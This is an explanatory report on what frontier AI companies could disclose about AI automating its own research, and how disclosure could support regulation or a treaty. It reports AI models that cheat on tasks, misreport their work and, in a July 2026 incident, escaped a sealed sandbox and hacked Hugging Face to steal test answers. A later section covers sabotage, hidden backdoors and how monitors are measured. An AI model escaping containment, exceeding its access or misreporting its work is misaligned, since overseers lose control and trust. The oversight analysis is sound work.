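# What AI companies could disclose before AI improves itself, and how it could inform a treaty

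## Background: AI that builds AI, and what governments cannot see

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems design and build their own successors, each of which does the same, with little or no human work. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in the 1960s. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. No company has built such a system, but AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that make them and do a growing share of the research.

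A few frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable, hold most of the evidence about how far AI has come in building AI. A government that wants to regulate this process, or agree with other governments to slow it, depends on what those companies disclose.

### How companies make a frontier model

Work on a new model starts with guesses about what might improve on the last one, such as a different training method or a better mix of data. Researchers have to choose which guesses to test because every test uses compute, the computing power that companies need to train, test and run models. Engineers write the code for small experiments, watch them run and fix what breaks. The ideas that work go into a large training run, which can last three months or more. The company then trains the model further on particular skills, tests what it can do and how it might be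 dangerous, and usually releases it.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as a ladder, with software and hardware engineering at the bottom, followed by running experiments, coming up with ideas for experiments, and, at the top, deciding the overall research program. The report came out of a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, when AI was mainly useful for engineering. One company employee was already using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. Companies also used models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade other models' answers.

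*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the best AI systems could finish AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023. Anthropic reports that AI writes over 80% of its approved code and completes 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision. But AI systems still sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misreport what they did, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging problems that experienced people can solve.

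AI research automation means handing AI research and engineering tasks from people to AI systems. It is a matter of degree, with full recursive self-improvement at the far end. People often confuse the two, partly because companies define the terms differently. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some developers count any contribution by AI to improving a model, while others mean AI doing the whole job alone. By the loose definition, it has been happening for years, since people use one generation of models to write code for the next, as the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points out in the article. By the strict definition, nobody has done it. "We are not there yet," Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself*, adding that it is not inevitable either. If a government asks a developer whether it is doing recursive self-improvement,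 the developer could therefore truthfully answer yes or no, depending on the definition. The government would learn more by asking which tasks the AI does and how closely people watch it.

### What outsiders miss

Anyone can test a released model, but a company may be using a different, unreleased model for its research. Companies often use a new model for their own projects before releasing it, which is known as internal deployment. Toner and colleagues note that the more research automation helps a company compete, the more reason it has to keep its best model internal for longer.

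An incident in July 2026 gave outsiders a glimpse of AI development they could not normally see. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was more capable, and OpenAI described it as an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release. Testing OpenAI's public products would not have revealed this second model. Nolan (2026) recounts in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face caught the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI had connected it to its own testing.

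Public benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, favor clean tasks with precise instructions and easy scoring, and research is mostly not like that. In January 2026 Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for the top two rungs of their ladder. A realistic one would need a company's own code, data and records of past experiments, which the company has good reason to keep private. A higher score also may not mean faster research, because success on benchmarks sometimes doesn't carry over to real work.

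Company records give more direct evidence of how far AI is building AI. They can show how often people have to step in, how spending is split between staff and machines, and how much less compute it now takes to reach the same training result. But outsiders who see these records may not be able to share them. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress, in a report that Anthropic commissioned. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence because it might help competitors.

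That redaction points to a complication: the right amount to disclose depends on who is receiving it. There are four main candidates.

- The public can debate the facts, vote on them and compare one company's claims with another's, but anything the public reads, rival companies and foreign intelligence services read too.
- A developer's home government can take secrets in confidence and act on them. It can also abuse them. Chan and colleagues give the example of a government that slows research at every company except a favored one.
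- An outside evaluator can look at raw records and publish only a judgment, which leaves everyone else trusting the evaluator.
- A foreign government has the least reason to believe what it hears. If two states ever agree to slow down together, each will want verification, meaning checks that do not depend on the other's word.

### Why ask before it happens

The main argument for early disclosure is that laws take years and treaties often take longer. If AI progress accelerates sharply, a government that starts gathering facts only then will be too late to use them.

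Chan and colleagues give the most careful version. Chan works at GovAI, an AI governance research institute, and his co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less. They focus on software improvements because a company can use a better model immediately, while new chips and data centers take years. In the feedback loop they describe, AI systems add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which add to it again.

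OpenAI alone can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the paper estimates a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people frontier developers now employ. This assumes that AI as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

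More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, though, because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. To see which effect wins, the authors borrow a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is the quality of AI software and $E$ is the amount of research labor. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra labor helps, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, $E$ grows in proportion to $A$, and the growth rate of $A$ becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. As the software improves, its growth rate therefore rises if the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ is above 1 and falls if $r$ is below 1.

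Past data from three subfields of AI give central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9. Using the averages ($\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$), each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months, which is little time to pass a law, let alone negotiate a treaty. Advances that take a year at today's pace would then take five weeks.

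That number is too uncertain to rely on heavily, and the paper does not do so. For two of the three subfields, the range of plausible values for $r$ extends below 1. The data also come from years when compute was growing fast, so some of the progress attributed to better ideas may have come from bigger computers, which would make the estimates of $r$ too high.

Compute could itself be a limit, because researchers need it to test their ideas. If useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software improvements alone cannot produce an explosion. It is unclear whether they do have to. Long training runs could also slow progress, however clever the researchers are.

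Tasks that resist automation could also limit the speedup. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 20% at their old speed, the whole process would run five times faster, and no improvement in the automated part could speed it up further. Toner and colleagues call this the Amdahl's law model, after a principle in computer science. They also describe a version in which people keep discovering new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, so progress is fast but people remain central to it. Their workshop participants split between expecting rapid acceleration and expecting a plateau, and Toner and colleagues doubted that new data would settle the matter in advance. New data could still narrow the range of expectations. For instance, better estimates of $r$ require figures on how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labor, and the companies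 have those figures.

The most alarming prominent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted on November 10 that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless AI development is deliberately and substantially slowed. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines among them, gave only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

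The biggest reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. The forecasters take this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given that less than a 4% chance by November. Their simpler extrapolations now put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to scenarios that fit METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

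These dates are very uncertain. The forecasters published in a hurry and warned of possible modeling errors. Their record is also mixed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Their dates also shift. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for a lesser milestone, full automation of coding, more than a year earlier, and then *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change in August. The latest jump relies heavily on one estimate about one company, for which METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. But if one partly redacted report can move specialists' forecasts by a year or so, they must have had very little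 inside information before it.

Some people distrust the companies' role in this. In a post quoted by Scientific American, Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were jumping on a "hype train". Salvaggio notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. That distrust is reasonable, but a motive to exaggerate is a reason to have someone outside the companies check their figures.

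The case for early disclosure also doesn't depend on the forecast being right. Toner and colleagues found broad agreement, even among people who disagreed about the odds, that an explosion was possible and worth preparing for. They worried that it could come as a surprise, because research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to act in the outside world. Reporting has drawbacks, above all the risk of leaking valuable methods, but a government can drop a reporting rule that turns out to be unnecessary. Without one, it could miss warning signs that it can't collect later.

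### The Pacing the Frontier letter

Many people inside the companies share the worry about timing. On July 28, 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of frontier developers published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They added that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

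The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to pause later but did not want a pause now.

That day, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list, which had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employees accounted for 533, OpenAI's for 330, Google's for 191, Meta's for 62, and those of all other employers combined for 18. By early August, Willison (2026) reported a total of 1,324. Pachocki signed, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought SpaceX's AI arm was conspicuously absent.

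The signatories were senior but made up a small minority of staff. A tally that thezvi quotes, based on LinkedIn headcounts, works out to about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's. A chief scientist's signature also did not commit the employer. On the day Zhao signed, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

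Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, made the opposite criticism, that the letter understated the danger. He thought it was decent by the standards of 2024 but objected to phrases like "emerging risks", which could mean anything from today's security failures to the end of humanity. In thezvi's view, the vagueness was deliberate and necessary to get so many signatures.

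The letter contains no demand for disclosure, but one signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, called for it in his own comment. He wanted to start with stronger domestic transparency about frontier training, internal deployment and the pace of progress, because the public and policymakers cannot make democratic decisions without that information. He did not think transparency would be enough to stop an international race. He wrote that countries would also need to build the capacity to coordinate in ways they can verify.

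## The information a government would need

Wolfe calls for transparency about training, internal deployment and the pace of progress, but doesn't specify exactly what a company would report. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed answer, a set of 14 metrics. Some track how much of the research AI does, and some track how fast AI is improving. Others concern the oversight gap, the difference between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets. AI could widen that gap by producing more code and experiments than people can read, or narrow it by taking over routine work so that people have more time to check.

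Toner and colleagues drew up their own list of indicators at their workshop and marked which would be easiest to collect and which would be most valuable. Neither list covers how well companies guard their models against theft or what would make a company stop, and a government would need to know both. Outsiders can count researchers on LinkedIn and estimate compute from spending, but most of the other information is in company records.

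### How much of the research AI does

The most obvious measure is the share of research that AI leads, which Anthropic put at 26% for its own work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Its model Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task. A separate Claude grader then rated each kind of task on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to AI working without people. A government deciding whether to require a minimum human role in AI research would want the AI-led share from every frontier developer, broken down by type of task.

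Grading tasks takes judgment, though, and companies could grade differently. Spending is easier to compare. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose reporting the capital share, the percentage of research spending that goes to compute:

$$\text{capital share} = \frac{\text{compute costs for R\&D}}{\text{total R\&D spending}} \times 100$$

Suppose a company spends $6 billion on research compute and $2 billion on researchers and everything else. Its capital share, the fraction of this spending that goes to compute, is 75%. If compute costs rise to $9 billion the next year and other costs stay the same, the share rises to 82%. The increase could mean that AI agents are doing work the company would once have hired people for, but it could also come from a bigger training run or more expensive chips. Accountants already have these figures, so the capital share would take little work to report, and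 a government could use it to decide which companies to examine more closely.

Records of how researchers spend their time would be more direct evidence. Software on their computers could log the working day, with an AI system classifying what is on the screen. The categories would include ordinary research, such as writing code, designing experiments and reading papers, and work with AI, such as instructing coding agents and reviewing what they produce. The company would report the mean and median share of time in each category, and how those shares change. Chan, Padarath and colleagues would treat a shift from doing research to directing AI as strong evidence of automation.

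The same logs would show how long people spend checking AI's work. If AI output tripled while review time did not change, a government would have grounds to require human review of the riskiest steps. But someone has to build the logging software first, and employees may not want to be monitored. The software would also miss thinking that researchers do away from their computers.

Headcount could badly mislead a government that used it as a substitute. People may become more valuable right up to full automation, because they do the part that AI still can't, so a company might keep hiring until shortly before it needs almost nobody. The mix of jobs may be more useful. Toner and colleagues suggest that a company laying off junior engineers while hiring research scientists probably expects to automate the engineering soon. They also suggest asking what fraction of improvements would merit listing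 AI as first author, and how much compute goes to experiments that AI designed. The compute figure would indicate how much the company trusts AI's judgment, because experiments can be expensive.

Staff surveys are easy to run and reveal few secrets, but they are weak evidence. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI tools made work three times as fast. The median estimates of how much AI raised the value of that work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. The same month, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the staff survey cited there provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Surveys may be more useful for comparing teams. If people who make models more capable report much larger speedups than people who work on safety, a government might decide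 to fund more safety research or require companies to fund it.

### Why one percentage cannot show the speed

Amdahl's law shows how little the share of automated work reveals about the pace of progress. If AI speeds up a share $p$ of the working time, and makes that part $s$ times faster, the speedup of the whole is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a project used to take 100 hours. If the work that filled 80 of those hours becomes ten times faster, it takes 8 hours. The other 20 hours remain, so the project takes 28 hours and is about 3.6 times as fast overall. If the same work becomes only twice as fast, the project takes 60 hours and is about 1.7 times as fast. A company could truthfully report "80%" in either case.

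Suppose that the 26% of Anthropic's work that AI leads corresponds to 26% of working time, and that AI does it instantly. All the work together would then go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. That is the maximum if the remaining 74% goes at its old speed, but it probably goes faster, since Anthropic reports that AI is at least a collaborator on over 90% of the work. If AI's help made that 74% a quarter faster, the total speedup would be about 1.7 times, which happens to match what Lifland and colleagues inferred for Anthropic in November. The quarter is an invented number, but AI's help with work it doesn't lead can matter as much to the total speedup as the work it leads.

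The same rise in the percentage of work done by AI can also have very different effects on speed. If AI does its part instantly, going from 10% to 15% raises the overall speed from 1.11 to 1.18 times the original, while going from 90% to 95% raises it from 10 to 20 times. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that if AI does nearly everything but people still set the research direction, automating that last step could accelerate progress dramatically while barely changing the reported percentage.

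The speedup a company reports from AI depends on what it counts, and Anthropic's figures are smaller when the measure covers more of the research process. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The Decoder notes that Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, and that 130 employees gave a median estimate of a fourfold boost to their output in March. In August the company said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

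Amdahl's law also leaves out compute, which may limit research however much labor AI adds. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily research labor can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their two models gave different answers. In the model built around frontier-scale experiments, labor and compute are complements, so adding one helps little without adding the other. A government therefore needs to measure research progress directly and know how companies use their compute.

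### Progress and compute

Compute efficiency is probably the best available measure of progress. If a company needs half as much compute this year as last year to reach the same test score, its efficiency has doubled. Companies have the training records to calculate this, although they might have to train some extra models to get an accurate number. In their paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider a speed limit on the growth of AI's abilities, which nobody could enforce without a measure like this.

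One drawback of measuring efficiency is that a company may need less and less compute to reach 50% on a test while the best score anyone can get stays at 75%. Another is that efficiency can rise for reasons unrelated to the automation of AI research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a comparison between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at a small scale of training, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as much compute. So a company's methods could become more efficient simply because it had bought more chips.

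Any measure of progress has to include unreleased models. Toner and colleagues considered the gap between a company's best internal and public models one of the easier things to disclose. A company could report when its staff began using each model, when it released the model, and how its internal and public models score on the same tests. If the gap grew, a government that tests models just before release would have to start testing them earlier.

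Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose that companies report how much compute they use for each stage of training, for experiments, for safety tests and other evaluations, and for running finished models. The figure for running models needs to be split between use by customers and use by the company's own staff. Both tend to rise as a company grows, but if internal use grows much faster than customer use, the company is probably handing more of its research to AI. Companies already track compute closely because they have to reserve hardware months before a large training run. They are also protective of the figures, and in 2024 many stopped publishing how much compute they use for training.

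A government might also want to know how much compute goes to safety research. A low figure wouldn't necessarily mean that a company neglects safety. IT之家 reports that when Anthropic published its compute split for one week in July, the company said safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. Staff numbers for each team would help show how much effort goes to safety.

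These figures would matter most if a government wanted to redirect research. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes setting thresholds for the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move resources into spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. To check whether the company had done so, officials would need to know how it divided its compute before and after.

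### Oversight and incidents

A company's permission list sets out what its AI agents may do without human approval, including whether they can change production code, start a training run, or open sensitive data. Companies have to decide this before they deploy agents, so reporting it mostly means writing the decisions down in one place. The list may overstate human control if people routinely approve whatever the agents request. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore want a short survey at each major decision, such as launching a large training run, on whether AI supplied the analysis, drafted the options, or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. A government could use the answers to decide which choices must stay with people.

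Companies could also check how well their reviewers catch faults. They could randomly sample AI-written code and analyses, then record whether a person reviewed each one, whether it was faulty, and how long the fault went unnoticed. If faults became more common while the amount of review stayed the same, the work would need more checking than it was getting.

Some failures look less like mistakes. A subversion incident is an attempt by an AI system to undermine the research it is working on, for instance by sabotaging an experiment, hiding a backdoor in code or rigging a test result. For each one, Chan, Padarath and colleagues would have the company record these details:

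- what the system did, when, on which task, and with how much freedom to act
- how the company detected it
- how much damage it did, or would have done had it succeeded
- whether it looked like the pursuit of a goal or more like a misunderstood instruction

The number of incidents means little unless a government also knows how good the company's monitoring is, because a company with poor monitoring will find very few. A red-teaming exercise can measure this. Staff tell a model to attempt sabotage in a replica of the company's research environment and count how many attempts the monitors catch. If the monitors catch 60% of these staged attempts, and also catch 12 real attempts in a month, the simplest estimate is that there were 20 real attempts and 8 went unnoticed. The true number could be much higher, since real attempts may be better hidden than staged ones.

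Company security teams would hold the logs, where they exist. If serious incidents increased, a government might require human approval for more actions, warn other developers, or shut down a dangerous experiment. Chan and colleagues want governments to create that last option in advance.

Officials should ask companies how much of their AI agents' work people read. At Anthropic, software flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further checks and passes roughly the 50 most urgent to human reviewers. That may be a sensible way to use reviewers' limited attention, but "we monitor our agents" could mean anything from this to a person reading every line.

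### Internal deployment, security and stopping plans

People worry about companies' internal use of their best models for two main reasons. A model with goals its developers never intended could work on its successors. A few people at one company could also gain a great deal of power before anyone outside noticed.

Internal models may also differ from public ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists three differences: companies configure internal models differently, give them privileged access and use them for high-stakes tasks. When users complain about how a public product behaves, the company often fixes it. An internal model has no outside users to complain, yet most legal duties begin only when a company releases a model.

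A government would need a register of the models in internal use, listing the date each one went into use, the teams using it, the systems it can access and any safeguards the company has removed. It would also need the company's safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that this use is safe enough. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) sets a modest standard for its contents. The company should understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its systems, even when AI does the training and testing. The company should also be able to detect internal agents that seriously misuse compute, for example by starting a training run without permission.

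A government should see the evidence behind a company's safety conclusion as well as the conclusion itself. METR judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. An official who read only the conclusion would have missed both problems. With the full safety case, a government could decide whether some models need approval before a company's own staff may use them.

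Security affects whether any of these decisions work. If thieves copy a model's weights, they can run it without the developer's safeguards, and a slowdown at one company achieves much less. If they take algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that get better models from the same compute, they can catch up using their own chips. No single number measures security, so a useful disclosure would cover how many people and AI agents can reach the weights, how well the company's defenses withstood hired attackers, and any thefts it knows about. It should also cover whether research agents can reach the internet. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face escaped from an environment that was supposed to be sealed. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require automated research to take place on isolated networks, and these facts would help them decide when that is worth the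 drawbacks.

Finally, a government would need to know the company's plans. Several developers have published thresholds for AI research automation, but they are hard to compare. Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe Anthropic's as the point at which one year brings as much AI progress as two years at the 2018–2024 rate. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. Google DeepMind recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. A government would want to know how each company tests for its threshold, when it expects to cross it, and who inside the company decides that it has.

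A government would also want to know under what conditions a company would stop training. Anthropic loosened its own rules in 2026, and Fortune (2026) reports that its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone while competitors continued. If companies will stop only when their rivals do, a government may need to set a trigger for stopping that binds all of them. In the research agenda for its in-house institute, Anthropic (2026) lists as an open question whether governments or companies should have the power to slow an intelligence explosion.

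### Who should see which facts

Toner and colleagues suggest that companies give detailed reports to the government and more general ones to the public. Chan, Padarath and colleagues rate how sensitive each metric is. They rate benchmark scores and staff surveys as low, the capital share as moderate, and compute use and AI's part in major decisions as high. Some evidence is too revealing even for a confidential report, but an inspector could examine it inside the company. The table shows one way to divide the facts.

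| Subject | Public | Government, in confidence | Inspector only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of research | Share of work AI leads; staff surveys | Capital share; researchers' time by team | Sampled tasks and how the company graded them |
| Progress | Test scores of released models; industry-wide efficiency trend | Each company's efficiency trend; scores of unreleased models | Training records; the methods behind the gains |
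| Compute | Industry-wide totals | Split among training, experiments, safety, internal use and customers | Logs from the computing clusters |
| Oversight | Summary of what agents may do alone | Full permission lists; AI's part in major decisions; fault rates | Samples of agents' work and of human reviews |
| Incidents | Counts by severity; any incident that harmed outsiders | Full reports, including failed attempts | Raw logs; details of how monitors work |
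| Internal deployment | Whether staff use a stronger model than the public can; summary of the safety case | Register of models; full safety case | The models themselves |
| Security | The standard the company says it meets | Results of break-in tests; known thefts | Access logs; unfixed weaknesses |
| Plans | Thresholds and promised responses | Expected dates; internal forecasts | Records of decisions to continue or stop |

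Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments might collect industry-wide totals for the most sensitive numbers, instead of a figure for each company. With so few frontier developers, totals may not hide much. If three companies report, each can subtract its own figure to get the sum of the other two, and then use a decent guess about one rival to estimate the other. Percentages and broad ranges would be safer to publish. Totals would also be of little use if one company were accelerating while the others stood still, so government officials would still need to see the separate figures.

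## The case for voluntary reporting by the companies

Most of what the public knows about AI research automation comes from figures that companies chose to publish. The first argument for keeping reporting voluntary is that the companies know their own work well. Anthropic, for example, tested whether its model Claude was getting better at deciding what a researcher should do next. From records of real research sessions, staff picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the person or the model had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 won 64%. On 127 other moments, when the person's next move had been a good one, the models won only about 20% of the time. A regulator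 would have struggled to design this test, because nobody outside the company knew what was in the records.

Companies can also publish quickly. Anthropic used work records from July 2026 to estimate that AI leads 26% of its research, and it had published the estimate by September 17.

Speed matters because measures of AI stop being useful as models improve. Scores on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real bugs in real software, rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. Scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research, rose from about 20% to the test's ceiling in fifteen months. If a law had required companies to report either score, they would now be reporting numbers that barely change. Anthropic, reporting voluntarily, was free to shift its emphasis from lines of code in June to the share of research that AI leads in September.

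Finally, companies can embarrass each other into publishing. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist released data on how fast the company's models had improved at predicting text (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). He wrote that the data would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify releasing it. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thanked him and added, "More than Anthropic did!" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Twelve days after OpenAI's post, Anthropic's chief science officer published his own company's curve, saying he was "responding in kind" (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

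That is good evidence that one company's disclosure can prompt another's. But both companies had already endorsed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, so they were the easiest to persuade.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration has made self-regulation its official policy. On September 29, 2026, the president and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day.) The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, which is SpaceX's AI arm, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The text is one page long, plus a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of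 control that companies should set up around frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
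4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei stressed the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks described it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

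The accord is a weak way to inform the public. Under its four layers, information goes up to the board, and a company could satisfy all of them without publishing any numbers. The commitment to meet regularly and agree on standards may be more promising, since those meetings could produce common definitions.

The board committee could still be useful. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee that heard directly from the safety staff might have taken those warnings more seriously, if its members had been independent enough to overrule the executives.

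### What Anthropic has published

The most frequently quoted figures come from Anthropic's June report, *When AI builds itself*. The first is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also said 90% or more, but they were including scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% conservative because its software misses some of the lines Claude wrote, and because the remainder includes code generated by other programs. The percentage does not measure how much direction Claude needed or how important the code was.

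The second figure is the eightfold rise in daily code per engineer since 2024, which Anthropic itself thinks overstates the gain. The introduction to the same report uses a different baseline, with engineers shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Output per engineer had already begun to climb in 2025, so the two baselines should give somewhat different multiples. The discrepancy may be small, but an outside auditor would probably have asked about it.

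Third, the 130 employees whose median estimate was a fourfold boost were comparing what they produced using Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, with what they would have produced without AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects that people would have worked on anyway, which excludes chores they took on because AI had made them easy. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, and cited METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

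The report also describes experiments in which Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic cautions against reading 52 as a real-world training speedup, because the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The comparison between models is more informative.

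Another experiment tested whether AI could run a research project from start to finish. The problem was how to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured progress against the gap between the weak supervisor's score on its own and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97% of it, using a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

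In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that every company track how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and where compute goes. Anthropic published its methods so that others could copy them. It wrote that "we should do everything possible to minimize the gap" between what labs and the public know (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

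The 26% figure for work led by AI is based on an Epoch AI scale that ranks such work above work on which AI collaborates with a person. AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, so at least 64% falls just below the level of work led by AI. A slightly more generous grader could move much of it up to that level.

Using Claude as both investigator and grader makes it practical to sort through thousands of tasks, but if Claude tends to overrate or underrate AI's contribution, the whole estimate will be skewed. Other companies would probably use their own models as graders, each with its own biases. They could reduce the problem by having people grade a random sample of the same tasks and publishing how often the human grades matched the model's.

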